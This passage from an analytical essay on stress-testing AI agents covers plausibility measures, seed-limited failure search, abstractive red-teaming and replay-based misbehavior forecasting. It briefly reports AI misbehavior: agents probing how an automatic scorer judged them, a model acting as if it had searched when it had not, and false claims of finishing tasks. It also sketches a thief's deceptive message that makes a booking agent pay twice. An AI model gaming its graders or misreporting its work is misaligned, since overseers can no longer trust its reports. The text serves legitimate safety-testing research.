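The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's ranking functions grade disbelief, usually in whole numbers. Rank 0 means unsurprising, and higher ranks mean greater surprise. Kern-Isberner, Skovgaard-Olsen and Spohn (2021), in *Ranking Theory*, express belief in a statement as disbelief in its opposite. A set of possibilities has the rank of its least surprising member, and the ranks of successive steps add up. If a payment timeout has rank 1 and a denied booking after a timeout also has rank 1, the double charge they lead to has rank 2, which makes it less surprising than an unprompted cancellation with rank 3.

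*Conditional Plausibility Measures and Bayesian Networks* (Halpern, 2014) gives the standard translation into probability, where rank k corresponds to εᵏ for some small ε. If ε is 1/100, the double charge has a probability of about 1 in 10,000 and the cancellation about 1 in a million.

Ranks fit AST most easily of the three alternatives. The search would subtract one point for each unit of surprise, instead of using the log probability, and look for the failure with the least total surprise. AST also assumes that each step depends only on the current state, and *A Qualitative Markov Assumption and its Implications for Belief Change* (2013) sets out a counterpart to this assumption for cases without numeric probabilities. Spohn stresses in *Knightian Uncertainty Meets Ranking Theory* that the theory covers how ranks should change with new evidence, so testers could revise them after an incident.

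An experienced engineer might be able to sort disturbances into orders of magnitude, but the result is coarse. With ε at 1/100, all eleven failing paths in the hotel simulation would round to rank 1, so the search could not prioritize any of them over the others. Ranks also don't accumulate across paths. A thousand separate paths of rank 2 still have rank 2 together, although their probabilities of 1 in 10,000 each add up to 10%, ten times the probability of a single path of rank 1.

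#### Dempster–Shafer plausibility

Dempster–Shafer theory assigns evidence to a set of options when the evidence is too vague to assign to a single one. Suppose testers read the logs of 100 failed payments. Sixty were clearly timeouts, ten were clearly refusals, and the other thirty could be either. The belief that a failed payment is a timeout is 0.6, which counts only the clear cases. Its plausibility is 0.9, which also counts the thirty unclear ones. For refusals, the belief is 0.1 and the plausibility is 0.4. The plausibility of an event equals 1 minus the belief in its opposite, and the gap between belief and plausibility shows how much of the evidence is vague.

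The two plausibilities add up to 1.3, so testers can't add plausibilities across paths, and no other formula can give the combined plausibility from the individual ones alone. If two failures each have a plausibility of 0.5, the plausibility that at least one occurs is 0.5 when the same vague evidence points to both, and 1 when separate evidence points to each. Friedman and Halpern make the same point about belief, which can be 0 for each of two options and 1 for the claim that one of them is true.

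Plausibility is slightly easier to work with along a path. Halpern finds no general rule for combining conditional beliefs, but plausibilities do multiply under Dempster's definition of conditioning, so AST could rank single paths by plausibility. Scoring a failure class would require going back to the evidence to find which sets of paths it supports. Three steps with four options each give 64 paths and about 18 billion billion sets of paths. The task is easier if the sets that carry evidence are nested, because plausibility is then a possibility measure, as *Visions of a generalized probability theory* (2018) explains.

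A disturbance with no evidence for or against it has a plausibility of 1, so searching for the highest plausibility also favors the disturbances testers know least about. The results would then be more useful for deciding what to measure next than for predicting failures.

### An update of a kind never seen before

Suppose the hotel's developer releases an update that lets its agent hire other agents. No earlier version of any hotel agent could do this, so the observed frequency of such updates is zero. Testers could classify it as a major model update and use the rate of one bad update in five from OpenAI's record with GPT-4o, or classify it as a new tool and use some other rate. Their estimate depends on the category they choose, and they can't determine the right category from any log.

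Experts can still hold degrees of belief about a harmful effect, but they have no track record with updates like this. If one gives the effect a 1% chance and another gives it 20%, nobody can say who is better calibrated before the update arrives. The update scores low on resemblance just because it is new, so a search guided by resemblance would give low priority to the failures that testers have prepared for least. Coherence works better as a criterion, because people can think through what an agent with hired help might do, though they will tend to give too much credit to a fluent account. Nothing rules the update out, but the same is true of thousands of others.

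Probabilities are also difficult to use here because they must add up to 1 across all the options, so testers need a complete list. An option that nobody thought of implicitly gets zero, and when somebody adds it, the probabilities of the others have to shrink. The English economist G. L. S. Shackle used degrees of "potential surprise" instead. As Dubois and Prade describe it, any number of rival hypotheses can have zero surprise at once, so adding another need not change the scores of the rest. Even so, no scoring method can rank an update that nobody has imagined, and a search can only try the disturbances that its simulator can produce.

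When someone has thought of a possible update, testers can start the simulation with it already installed and search for the most likely failure given that update. They would then report their estimate of the update's probability separately, with their reasons, instead of multiplying an unstated guess into the probability of the failure.

### A disturbance chosen by an attacker

Now suppose the hotel's agent belongs to a thief. In the usual disturbance model, the probability of a disturbance doesn't depend on whether it causes a failure. That is reasonable for a timeout, which is no more likely to happen when it would do harm. But the thief chooses a message because it makes the booking agent pay twice. Once the message has worked, the thief sends it on every booking, even though an honest hotel agent might produce it only once in a billion replies.

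On this argument, likelihood is the wrong measure whenever an opponent chooses the disturbance. Testers should consider only what the opponent can do and look for any failure within those limits. This approach is called falsification, and under it a failure is plausible if it is not ruled out.

But an opponent with enough freedom always wins, so someone still has to decide what a realistic thief can do. The same problem led Lee and colleagues to use likelihood.

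Defenders of likelihood reply that attackers have costs, knowledge and habits, all of which testers can model. Suppose a deceptive message costs the thief $1 to send, works one time in fifty and brings in $200. The expected profit is $3 per message. Breaking into the payment company might cost $100,000, which is profitable only if the thief can take $200 from more than 500 cards. A thief also can't exploit a flaw in a tool without knowing that the booking agent uses that tool. And thieves tend to repeat what has worked.

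Some attacks are more plausible than others, but past attacks are a poor source for the probabilities because they show what worked against the old defenses. If developers block deceptive messages, a thief who relied on them will move to the next easiest method, which may hardly appear in the logs. Testers therefore need to model how attackers choose a method given the system's current defenses, not just count how often each attack occurred.

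One compromise is to assign a probability to the presence of an attacker but not to the message the attacker sends. Suppose 1 booking in 10,000 involves a hostile hotel agent that can send any message. The message that causes the failure then scores 1, because the attacker will choose it, and the path starts from a probability of 1 in 10,000. If testers scored the message by its frequency in honest traffic, the path would start from 1 in a billion and almost disappear from the ranking. The compromise is pessimistic because it assumes that the attacker finds the message. If AST needed a million simulated bookings to find it, an attacker who is blocked after a few attempts on real agents may never do so.

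Resemblance does little to help detect a thief, who has every reason to make a message look ordinary. Judging by coherence carries a different risk, because an attack comes with a motive, and a motive can make an event seem more likely. Tversky and Kahneman described a smuggler under police investigation and asked students to rank the police's possible conclusions by likelihood. Only 23% ranked "killed one of his employees" as more likely than drug addiction. When the statement added that he did it to stop the employee from talking to the police, 50% did. Security reviewers may similarly overrate the likelihood of a theft with a clear motive relative to an accidental double charge.

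The same problem can arise when an agent has no criminal owner. The OpenAI agents that tried to learn how an automatic scorer judged them also chose actions for their effect, and how often those actions occur in ordinary use would have poorly predicted what the agents did.

### Plausibility without probability

Scenario planners, who help organizations prepare for several possible futures, have long disagreed about whether to assign probabilities to them. Planners at Shell avoided probabilities in the 1970s and 1980s because assigning them requires a complete list of mutually exclusive outcomes. In *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*, Derbyshire argues that Shackle's work can support planners' use of plausibility instead of probability and their attention to extreme outcomes.

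Ramírez and Selin (2014) are less partisan. Their *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning* traces the history of both terms and questions whether planners have to choose between them. It is a conceptual paper that offers tentative propositions, so it can't show that planners who leave out probabilities make better decisions. Schmidt-Scheele (2020), in *The Plausibility of Future Scenarios*, adds that earlier research left the foundations of plausibility unexplored, even though planners use the concept widely.

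Ranking failures by plausibility lets testers of agents discuss a strange failure and prepare for it without first inventing a probability. The ranking is less useful when they have to decide what to fix. Suppose a company handles a million bookings a year and ranks a $20 double charge as more plausible than a failure that costs $20,000. If the double charge affects 1 booking in 1,000, it costs $20,000 a year. The expensive failure would cost $10 million a year if it affected 1 booking in 2,000, and $200 a year if it affected 1 in 100 million. The ranking is the same at both rates, but at the higher rate the company should fix the expensive failure first, and at the lower rate it can probably ignore it.

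Ranking functions would be enough to tell these two cases apart if the testers fix ε, but plain words such as "plausible" and "less plausible" would not. With ε at 1/100, a probability of 1 in 2,000 rounds to rank 2, and 1 in 100 million is rank 4.

*The concept of plausibility in a risk analysis context* (Glette-Iversen, Aven and Flage, 2022) reviews how risk analysts use the term and finds that it mixes likelihood with a judgment about the strength of the supporting knowledge. It recommends stating both, giving the likelihood as an imprecise probability (a range instead of a single number). This would improve most reports of agent failures. Analysts are uncomfortable writing "between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 2,000, based on no observed cases", but the company can see from this range that finding out more could be worth millions, which it can't see from the word "plausible".

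Some fixes don't need this much care. If the payment tool can refuse to charge the same booking number twice, turning that check on takes little work and stops many kinds of double charge, whether they begin with a timeout, a faulty update or a thief.

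## Why the most likely failure depends on how disturbances are described

Testers who use probability to measure plausibility still have to decide how to describe each disturbance. They can record a delay in seconds or on a logarithmic scale, and a hotel agent's refusal word for word or just as "denied". These choices can change which failure adaptive stress testing (AST) returns, even when the system and the true frequencies stay the same.

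### Seconds or log-seconds

Suppose the booking agent can fail in two ways while it waits for the payment tool to confirm a payment. If the confirmation arrives within 0.2 seconds, the agent is still recording the payment and misses the confirmation. If the confirmation takes 4 seconds or more, the agent gives up waiting. In both cases it pays again. The delay x, in seconds, has a lognormal distribution with μ = 0 and σ = 1, so the natural logarithm of x has a standard normal distribution, and half of all confirmations arrive within one second.

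The density of x in seconds is

e^(−(ln x)²/2) / (x√(2π))

This curve peaks at about 0.37 seconds. The density is therefore highest at 0.2 seconds among the fast failures, where it is about 0.546, and at 4 seconds among the slow ones, where it is about 0.038. AST returns the fast failure because its density is higher.

If the simulator draws ln x instead of x, the x in the denominator disappears. The density becomes 0.153 for the slow failure and 0.109 for the other, so AST returns the slow failure. If the engineers describe the disturbance in replies per second, the slow failure's density is 28 times the other's.

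| | Fast failure (0.2 s or less) | Slow failure (4 s or more) |
|---|---|---|
| Peak density, delay in seconds | 0.546 | 0.038 |
| Peak density, delay in log-seconds | 0.109 | 0.153 |
| Peak density, replies per second | 0.022 | 0.610 |
| Total probability | 0.054 | 0.083 |

Switching to a logarithmic scale can change which failure has the highest probability density, because density is probability per unit and the logarithmic scale stretches some parts of the range more than others. A logarithmic step of 0.1 covers about 0.02 seconds near the fast failure and 0.4 seconds near the slow one. The total probability of each kind of failure is an area under the density curve, so it stays the same even though the curve's height changes.

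Statisticians have long complained that the most probable value of a quantity depends on how the quantity is described. Druilhet and Marin (2007), in *Invariant HPD credible sets and MAP estimators*, give an example in which every success rate is equally credible before a single trial, which succeeds. The most credible success rate afterwards is 100% if we describe it as a probability, 67% if we use the logarithm of the odds, and 33% if we use the odds. A case study on the website of Stan, a programming language for statistics, also shows that a change of variable moves the peak of a distribution but leaves averages over it unchanged.

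Druilhet and Marin propose fixing this by dividing the density by a reference density that changes along with the variable. They derive the reference density from how much an observation reveals about the unknown parameter. A payment delay isn't an unknown parameter that testers are estimating, so this derivation doesn't apply directly. Testers would have to choose a reference density themselves, and the most likely failure would depend on that choice instead of the choice of variable.

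Changing the unit of time can change which failing path ranks as most likely. Switching from seconds to milliseconds divides the density of each delay by 1,000. This leaves the ranking unchanged if every path contains the same number of delays, but the paths of agents rarely do. For example, one failing path might have one delay and another two, each with a density of 2 per second. In seconds, the paths score 2 and 4, so the path with two delays ranks higher. In milliseconds, they score 0.002 and 0.000004, so the path with one delay ranks higher. The same problem arises when paths mix delays with discrete events. A lost message with probability 0.1 ranks below a delay with density 0.5 per second, but above the same delay measured in milliseconds, where its density is 0.0005.

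This affects published results too. Lee and colleagues give densities for whole aircraft encounters, from 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ to 2.7 × 10⁻⁴, and treat them as an unnormalized measure of likelihood. They call a 40-second encounter with density 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ more likely than a 50-second one with density 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁴, a difference of a factor of about 68,000. But if the ten extra seconds add ten draws of a vertical rate, switching from feet per minute to feet per second would raise the longer encounter's density relative to the shorter one's by a factor of 60¹⁰, or about 6 × 10¹⁷, which would reverse the ranking.

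### Counting paths

Testers can avoid densities by sorting delays into bins, such as "under 0.2 seconds", and giving each bin a probability. But the most likely failure can still depend on how they choose the bins.

Suppose one failing path has a probability of 10⁻⁴ and 10,000 others have a probability of 10⁻⁷ each. AST returns the first path because it is 1,000 times as likely as any other. But the other 10,000 paths have a combined probability of 10⁻³, ten times that of the path AST returned.

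This is common in agent ecosystems. A payment tool that rejects a card sends the same error code every time, which gives one path, but a hotel agent can word a denied booking in thousands of ways, each of which is a separate path. A search over exact messages will therefore tend to find failures caused by software with fixed outputs and miss those caused by agents that write sentences. If the testers record only that the agent denied the booking, the 10,000 paths become a single path with probability 10⁻³, which is now the most likely one.

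Extra detail doesn't always change the ranking. If every path contains three messages and the testers start recording which of 1,000 equally likely milliseconds each one arrives in, each path splits into a billion versions. All the probabilities shrink by the same factor, so the order stays the same. The order changes when some disturbances are described in more detail than others, such as when wordings are described in more detail than error codes.

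### Longer paths

Each further step multiplies the probability of a path by a number no greater than 1. Suppose the same mistake can lead to a double charge after 3 messages or after 30, and each of the 27 extra messages is ordinary and has a probability of 0.5. The longer path then scores about 130 million times lower. This is because longer chats can go in more ways, so each particular conversation tends to be less likely. People often correct text scores for length by averaging over the words, but an average per step is no longer the probability of the path.

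Length also makes the most likely failure unrepresentative. Suppose a run has 50 steps, each of which goes normally with probability 0.9 and has a small hitch otherwise. The single most likely run has no hitches, and its probability is about 0.5%. Each run with exactly five hitches has a probability of only about 9 in 100 million, but there are more than two million of them, so together they make up 18% of all runs. A search for the most likely failure will therefore return a run in which everything that isn't needed for the failure goes perfectly, which is unlike most failures in practice.

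### The problem with timestamps

Testers can't just set a minimum probability and reject any input below it, for reasons Roger (2025) explains in *Project*, a short research proposal from an Anthropic researcher. Roger wants to find inputs that would make a model misbehave with ordinary, well-meaning users. Existing searches either allow any input, which mostly turns up jailbreaks, or require inputs that seem natural, which leads to arguments about cherry-picking.

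Real inputs contain high-entropy details, which have so many possible values that any given value is improbable. An agent's work log, for example, may hold dozens of timestamps precise to the millisecond. Any particular set of timestamps is extremely unlikely, so a minimum probability strict enough to exclude contrived inputs would also exclude all the real ones.

Requiring inputs to look realistic doesn't help either. Roger suspects that a carefully chosen combination of timestamps could trigger bad behavior, much as tiny changes to an image can make an image classifier mislabel it. Suppose a log contains five timestamps, which allow 10¹⁵ combinations of milliseconds, and the agent misbehaves on one combination in a billion. A search that finds such a combination will return a log that looks normal and is as likely as one with any other combination. Yet the chance that any of a million real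 logs would trigger the misbehavior is only about 0.1%.

Short inputs have the same problem. Roger showed a language model several requests from AdvBench, a collection of brief harmful requests, and measured the probability it gave to another one, which was around 2⁻³⁰, or about one in a billion. Suppose a billion such requests are equally likely. If a model fails on only one of them, a deployment with a million requests will probably have no failures. If it fails on 1% of them, the same deployment will have about 10,000. In both cases, any failing request that a tester finds has a probability of one in a billion, so the tester can't tell from that probability which case is true.

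### Limiting the search to a set of seeds

Roger's proposed remedy is to limit how many inputs the search may choose from. It has three steps.

1. Developers train a simulator, SIM, to imitate the inputs of benign users. Given a random seed, which is a number that fixes all its random choices, SIM always produces the same input.
2. They allow the search to use only the inputs that SIM produces from seeds 1 to N, where N is the number of inputs they expect in deployment.
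3. They split each seed into parts, so that the search can steer towards failures without generating all N inputs.

The second step replaces likelihood with counting. If a fraction q of all inputs causes the failure, the chance that at least one of N inputs causes it is 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ. With a million inputs, this is 63% if q is one in a million and 0.1% if q is one in a billion. The formula applies to both simulated and real inputs, so the simulated seeds are likely to include a failure only if the deployment is likely to have one too. When q is close to 1/N, one set of inputs can still include a failure while the other doesn't, because they are separate random draws.

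Counting also avoids the earlier problems. A million simulated delays will include about 54,000 that are too fast and 83,000 that are too slow, whether the simulator works in seconds or log-seconds. The 10,000 wordings of a denial will appear about 1,000 times in total, and the error code about 100 times.

The third step is necessary because trying every seed takes as much computation as running the deployment. In Roger's simplest version, one seed controls the first half of an input, another controls the second half, and each runs from 1 to √N. If N is a million, there are 1,000 openings and 1,000 continuations of each. A person or a language model can pick the most promising opening and then try its continuations, which takes about 2,000 simulations instead of a million.

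A search that simulates 1,000 openings, with 1,000 continuations of each, usually misses failures that depend on a rare opening. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 opens in a way that reliably triggers a failure. A deployment with a million conversations will contain about ten of these, but the chance that the search includes even one such opening is only 1%. The average number of failures is the same in the search and the deployment, because a rare opening that does appear in the search has 1,000 continuations, but the search will nearly always find no failures of this kind.

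Roger calls this version a caricature and prefers a flexible one. The search starts with one seed, generates some number of tokens (the words and word fragments that language models produce), switches to another seed, and so on. It can leave most of an input alone and change only the point where the text turns in an unhelpful direction. More switches give the search more freedom, so Roger wants to penalize them. Roger suggests writing the seeds and the gaps between switches in binary, putting a 2 between them, and reading the result in base 3. Using seed 5 for three tokens and then seed 2 gives 101211210, which is 7,905 when read in base 3. The input then counts as if it had come from seed 7,905, which is acceptable for a deployment with a million inputs but not for one with a thousand. Roger doesn't think the exact formula matters much.

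### How accurate the simulator has to be

All of this assumes that SIM reproduces the true distribution of inputs. Roger calls the assumption "somewhat unrealistic, but it's probably fine." Recent tests of simulated users give reasons to doubt that it is fine.

*CUEing User Simulators* (2026) compares simulated users with real people on τ²-Bench, a test of agents in conversation with users. The agent succeeded in 61% of conversations with people, and people caused 21% of the failures. With one type of simulated user built on GPT 5.4 Mini, the agent succeeded in 50% to 56% of conversations, but the simulated users caused 59% to 65% of the failures. When failures caused by users or the test environment were removed, the success rates almost matched, at 74–75% for the simulation and 75% for people. That is a good result for testers who care about average performance, but a search for failures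 would mostly find mistakes that real users don't make.

Simulated users also deviate from their assigned goals. In *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026), a standard simulator failed to follow its goal in 137 of 500 workflows. Half of its errors were skipping steps, doing them out of order or switching to a fallback too early. An improved method cut the failed workflows to 34, but that still leaves 7% of conversations in which the user does something the script ruled out.

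Roger's method needs far more accuracy than these tests can measure. Suppose SIM produces a certain odd message once in 10,000 inputs, while real users send it once in 10 million. A million seeds will contain about 100 copies, and a million real inputs will probably contain none. The error would not visibly change an average success rate, but a search for failures could easily settle on that message. To detect the error directly, developers would need records of millions of real inputs. They would need even more for conversations between several agents, because Roger's extension to longer conversations requires SIM to imitate the environment's replies as well as the user's.

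The simulator in Roger's proposal also covers only benign users. Thieves, who choose a message because it works, need separate treatment.

### Seeds in adaptive stress testing

Lee and colleagues' version of AST already searches over random seeds, because it cannot observe the internal state of the software under test. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which tries sequences of choices and spends more effort on those that have scored well. Roger suggests the same kind of algorithm as a baseline for searching split seeds.

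AST, by contrast, has no limit tied to deployment. The search can choose a new seed at every step, which amounts to splitting the seed as finely as possible. In the tests with two aircraft, each search ran 2,000 simulations of up to 50 steps and could try about 320 seeds for the first step alone under its settings. Even with just two seeds to choose from at each step, a 36-second encounter could unfold in about 69 billion ways. By Roger's standard, the resulting collision would be heavily cherry-picked.

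This freedom makes AST effective. Given the same computing time, plain random sampling found no collisions, while tree search found more the longer it ran. AST then depends on the likelihood term to bring the search back to believable paths, so it has the same problems with units, counting and length. Roger's limit avoids those problems, but it only separates acceptable inputs from unacceptable ones and doesn't rank the failures.

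Neither approach can correct a bad simulator. Lee and colleagues based their model of pilots on radar data, which is much better evidence than anyone has for agents. They still judged that sudden aggressive maneuvers were rarer in reality than in their model, because the simulator left out the early warnings that make pilots more careful. A limit on the number of seeds would not have removed this excess of aggressive pilots.

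### Searching for categories instead of strings

Another way to avoid improbable details is to search for a kind of input rather than a particular one. In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, an Anthropic Fellows Program project, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) search for categories of user queries, described in plain language, that often lead a model to break a principle such as "The assistant should not be sexist." A category might read "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles." Many different queries fit that description, so the exact wording of any one doesn't matter.

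The researchers collected 1.4 million real queries from public datasets and had a language model describe each of them with ten attributes. They used the results to train two generators. The category generator produces descriptions in roughly the proportions found in the data, and the query generator writes realistic queries that fit a given description. To score a category, the researchers draw 16 queries from it and send them to the model under test. A third model rates how badly each response violates the principle, and the average of these ratings is the category's score.

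They then search for high-scoring categories with two algorithms:

- Category-Level RL uses reinforcement learning to train the category generator to produce categories with higher scores. The query generator stays fixed, which keeps the individual queries natural.
- Query-Category Iteration keeps a small pool of the queries that have led to the worst responses. A language model writes a category that captures what they have in common. The algorithm draws new queries from that category, from broader versions of it and from random categories, puts the worst ones in the pool and repeats the process.

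The study covers seven models and 12 principles, but not every pairing of the two. It found that GPT-4.1-Mini recommended homemade weapons and lockpicks to users who asked about prison survival tools, and that Claude Sonnet 4 reminisced about a childhood in China when users wanted a casual essay about the Spring Festival. An extra filter excluded queries that openly asked for bad behavior, so these failures came from innocent requests.

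For the main comparison, the researchers tested four models on three principles. They tested all 12 principles only on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each method could send 102,400 queries. The baseline, which Rahn and colleagues liken to "simulating a deployment", drew 6,400 categories at random and used 16 queries on each. Reinforcement learning and the iterative method both found much worse categories than the baseline in every setting. On the principle against advocating AI supremacy, for example, the worst random category for Llama scored 2.87, compared with 11.7 for reinforcement learning and 10.9 for the iterative method. The iterative method needed fewer queries to find bad categories, but reinforcement learning usually ended with slightly higher scores.

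These results show that the algorithms are good at finding categories with bad responses, but those categories may not be the ones that matter most in deployment, because the score ignores how often users send such queries. Suppose one category covers one query in a million and leads to violations half the time, while another covers 1% of queries and leads to violations once in a thousand. In a billion queries, the first causes 500 violations and the second causes 10,000. If the violations are equally bad, the search will still score the first category 500 times higher.

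The score also rewards narrow categories. When Rahn and colleagues removed attributes from a category at random, the category's average score fell. Reinforcement learning found categories with more than ten attributes, including one for queries that contain Spanish profanity and end in "Comenzamos!" Categories this specific are close to being single strings. A standard penalty for straying from the original category generator might have limited this, but the researchers dropped it because it made training unstable. The iterative method limits the number of attributes, so its categories tend to be broader.

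Testers could add frequency to the score, but they shouldn't take it from the category generator. That model gives the probability of a description, and two descriptions of the same queries can have very different probabilities. It would be better to sample real queries and count how many fit the category. If 20 out of 100,000 do, the category covers about 0.02% of traffic, however it is worded. Multiplying that share by the category's violation rate estimates the fraction of all traffic that falls in the category and causes a violation, which is what developers want to know.

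### Where to draw failure classes

Besides grouping inputs into query categories, testers can group failures into classes and rank the classes by total probability. This solves the problems with units and counting. The slow confirmations outrank the fast ones by 0.083 to 0.054 on any scale, and the 10,000 wordings of a denial count as one class with probability 10⁻³.

AST returns individual paths, so it doesn't produce these totals. Lipkis and Agogino suggest using what the search has learned to start a random sampler that produces many separate failures in proportion to their probability. Testers could then count how many fall into each class, although a sampler that starts near the most likely failures might not reach the others.

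They would still have to decide where one class ends and another begins. Suppose an engineer splits the slow class in two because delays of more than 6 seconds come from a different fault than delays of 4 to 6 seconds. The new classes have probabilities of about 0.046 and 0.037, so the fast failure is again the most likely. A team that wants its own component to look reliable could divide that component's failures into small classes and group other components' failures into large ones.

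Analysts can also disagree in good faith about how to classify failures. Lee and colleagues grouped their aircraft collisions by hand and found that few had a single cause. Most combined several factors, such as a badly timed climb during a turn, so the same collision could reasonably belong to more than one class. *Memphis* (2026), a study of AI agents in a simulated task, compared three sets of labels for the same 30 attempts, one from the researchers and one from each of two AI models. The two models agreed on 107 of 120 labels. But for one of the two agents studied, the most common failure depended on who did the labeling. It was the use of unsuitable stands for equipment in the researchers' labels, and giving up a search too early in both AI models' labels.

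*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to decide whether a failure belongs to a new class. Testers can use a fixed list of classes, measure how similar the failure is to earlier ones, or check whether the fixes for earlier failures would also have prevented this one.

A fixed list of failure classes makes results comparable. For instance, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) tracks the same categories of misbehavior, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task, in simulated and real conversations. But a failure that nobody listed gets no class of its own, which is a serious drawback when agents keep acquiring new abilities.

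Grouping cases by similarity can handle new failures, but cases that look alike don't always fail alike. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested models on families of four closely related questions. The five best models got at least one answer right in every family, but on average they answered all four questions correctly four times each in only 86% of families. A class that contains every variant of a question would therefore often mix successes with failures. *FailureScope* (2026) groups questions by how 18 models perform on them and compares these groups with ones based only on meaning. Doing the same for agents would require running many different agents through the same situations.

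The choice of classes also affects when testing can stop. Li and colleagues calculate an upper limit on the probability that the next test will reveal a failure of an unseen class, and developers can check this limit after every test without invalidating the guarantee. The effect of the choice is easier to see in their baseline, the older Good–Turing estimate, which divides the number of classes seen exactly once by the number of tests. Suppose 1,000 tests produce 30 failures. If the testers treat every failure as its own class, the estimated chance of a new kind of failure on the next test is 3%. If they sort the failures into two classes, with 18 in one and 12 in the other, the estimate is zero. Li and colleagues' guarantee holds for any consistent rule for sorting failures, so a developer who wants to finish testing sooner has a reason to prefer broad classes.

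Grouping failures by the fix that would prevent them is probably the best of the three rules for testers deciding what to repair. For example, the payment tool's check for repeated booking numbers would stop the double charge after a fast confirmation, a slow one or any of the 10,000 denials, so all of these belong in one class. The total probability of that class is the benefit of adding the check. This rule can be abused too, because switching off the booking agent would prevent every failure and so put them all in one class. Testers should therefore list the fixes they would accept before the search begins.

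## Learning a disturbance model from recorded behavior

Sorting failures by the fix that would prevent them tells testers which probabilities to add up, but they still need to estimate those probabilities. The obvious source is a record of how a system's surroundings have behaved. Such a record is a sample from the deployment distribution, meaning the true frequencies of the inputs and events the system meets in use. In software engineering, an operational profile is an estimate of the share of each kind of demand, and each share can be given as an interval. Aviation records were good enough to estimate much more than shares.

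### The radar model

*Correlated Encounter Model for Cooperative Aircraft in the National Airspace System* (Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues, 2008) describes a model that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory built for the US aviation regulator. From December 2007 to August 2008, the laboratory collected data from more than 120 radars, covering about 24 million flight hours. The researchers then used software to search for pairs of aircraft that came close enough for a collision avoidance system to matter. A coarse filter found 5.2 million candidates. The researchers removed poor tracks, pairs flying without air traffic control, formation flights, parallel landings and flights in special airspace, which left 411,867 encounters.

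The model describes each encounter with sixteen variables, including altitude, initial airspeed and how close the aircraft came to each other. Twelve are fixed for the whole encounter. The other four, the turn rate and climb rate of each aircraft, can change every second. One part of the model draws the starting situation, and another draws the next second's rates given the current ones. This second part has the form p(x | s) that AST needs.

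To estimate the second part, the researchers sorted the rates into bins and counted how often aircraft moved from one bin to another. They had about 20 million one-second steps, far too few to estimate a separate probability for every combination of values. *A Comprehensive Aircraft Encounter Model of the National Airspace System* (Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues, 2008), a shorter account of the project, describes their solution, a Bayesian network in which each variable depends directly on only a few others. In a companion model for aircraft outside air traffic control, the network needed 9,296 probabilities instead of 7,651,840. A network with no links between variables would have needed just 16, but its simulated aircraft would have combined fast climbs with fast turns far too often.

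Aviation suited this approach well. A few physical quantities describe most of what an aircraft is doing, and they largely determine what it can do a second later. The radars covered every airline, and the laboratory made its tables public. Near-collisions are rare, but ordinary close passes are common and show how pilots fly in the minute before a near-collision. Air traffic also changes slowly. The US models that this one replaced were more than ten years old, whereas GPT-4o had five major updates in about a year.

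### What a search does with thin data

A search for failures tends to use the parts of a disturbance model that are based on few records, where the modelers' choices matter most. Kochenderfer and colleagues added one to every count so that no change of rate would have zero probability. Suppose a simulated pilot can move to any of nine bins of climb rate, one of which the radars never observed in that situation. The unseen bin gets a probability of 1/109 if the situation has 100 records, but 1/10,009 if it has 10,000. The model makes the maneuver about 92 times as likely in the first case only because there are fewer records, and AST will be biased toward using it there.

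The bins cause a similar problem. Every turn rate between 3.5 and 6 degrees per second is equally likely within its bin, so the search can pick the worst one without making the encounter less likely. The model may also leave out some real extreme maneuvers, because the researchers deleted all turns faster than 10 degrees per second and climbs faster than 5,000 feet per minute as radar errors. These problems should have little effect on an average over millions of simulated encounters, which the model was built to estimate.

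Some pilots in the records were probably obeying alerts from the collision avoidance system already in service. The researchers couldn't tell which ones but expected the effect to be small, because US pilots responded to relatively few alerts. This problem is much worse in logs of AI agents, where nearly every reply depends on what some other system just did.

Lee and colleagues searched for collisions between two aircraft, using the radar model for the starting positions and the pilots' intended maneuvers. Other parts of their disturbance model were assumptions, such as pilots always obeying an alert after a fixed delay. The radar model doesn't cover encounters between three aircraft, so they designed the starting distribution for those by hand. They spaced the aircraft evenly around a circle, pointed them at the center, and drew speeds and altitudes uniformly from chosen ranges. Models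 learned from recordings of two actors could have the same limit in agent ecosystems, where even a simple hotel booking involves a user, two agents and a payment tool.

### Replaying recent conversations

Nobody has a national radar network for AI agents, but companies that run chatbots do keep conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, researchers at OpenAI use them to forecast how often a new model will misbehave:

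1. They pick user messages at random from recent conversations with an earlier model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit looks for new kinds of misbehavior, and a grading model counts the known kinds. The share of replies with each kind is the forecast.
4. After the release, they apply the same graders to real conversations and compare the rates.

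Here the recorded conversations serve as the disturbance model, and the new model is the system under test. Testers don't need to invent users or guess how common each request is, because a random sample of the conversations contains requests in roughly the right proportions.

The study covers four deployments in the GPT-5 series and about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Three of the analyses were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions for 20 categories of misbehavior before they looked at the actual rates, although the predictions used a software change the researchers made after the release.

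Two simpler methods served as baselines for the replays. One extrapolates from "challenging prompts", which are real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, and covers only categories of forbidden content. The other assumes that every rate is unchanged from the previous model.

Replaying was good at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. Among rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it got the direction right 84% of the time. Where it could be compared with the challenging prompts, it was right 92% of the time, against 54% for the prompts. The size of the rates was harder to predict. For GPT-5.4, replaying beat the challenging prompts in six of nine categories, but it beat the assumption of no change in only 11 of 20, and its average score was no better. It did win in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but testers only find out which categories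 those are after the release.

A prediction of "no change" was hard to beat, which is mildly good news for anyone building a disturbance model from old logs. When a model replaces a similar one, many behaviors stay about as common as before, but the exceptions can be large. GPT-5.1 had introduced "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2. In an AST search, underestimating an event's probability by a factor of 21 lowers the estimated probability of every path that contains it as much as adding a step with a probability of 5% would.

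Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay software and the real service. If the software had matched the service perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. So the users of one model represented the users of the next fairly well.

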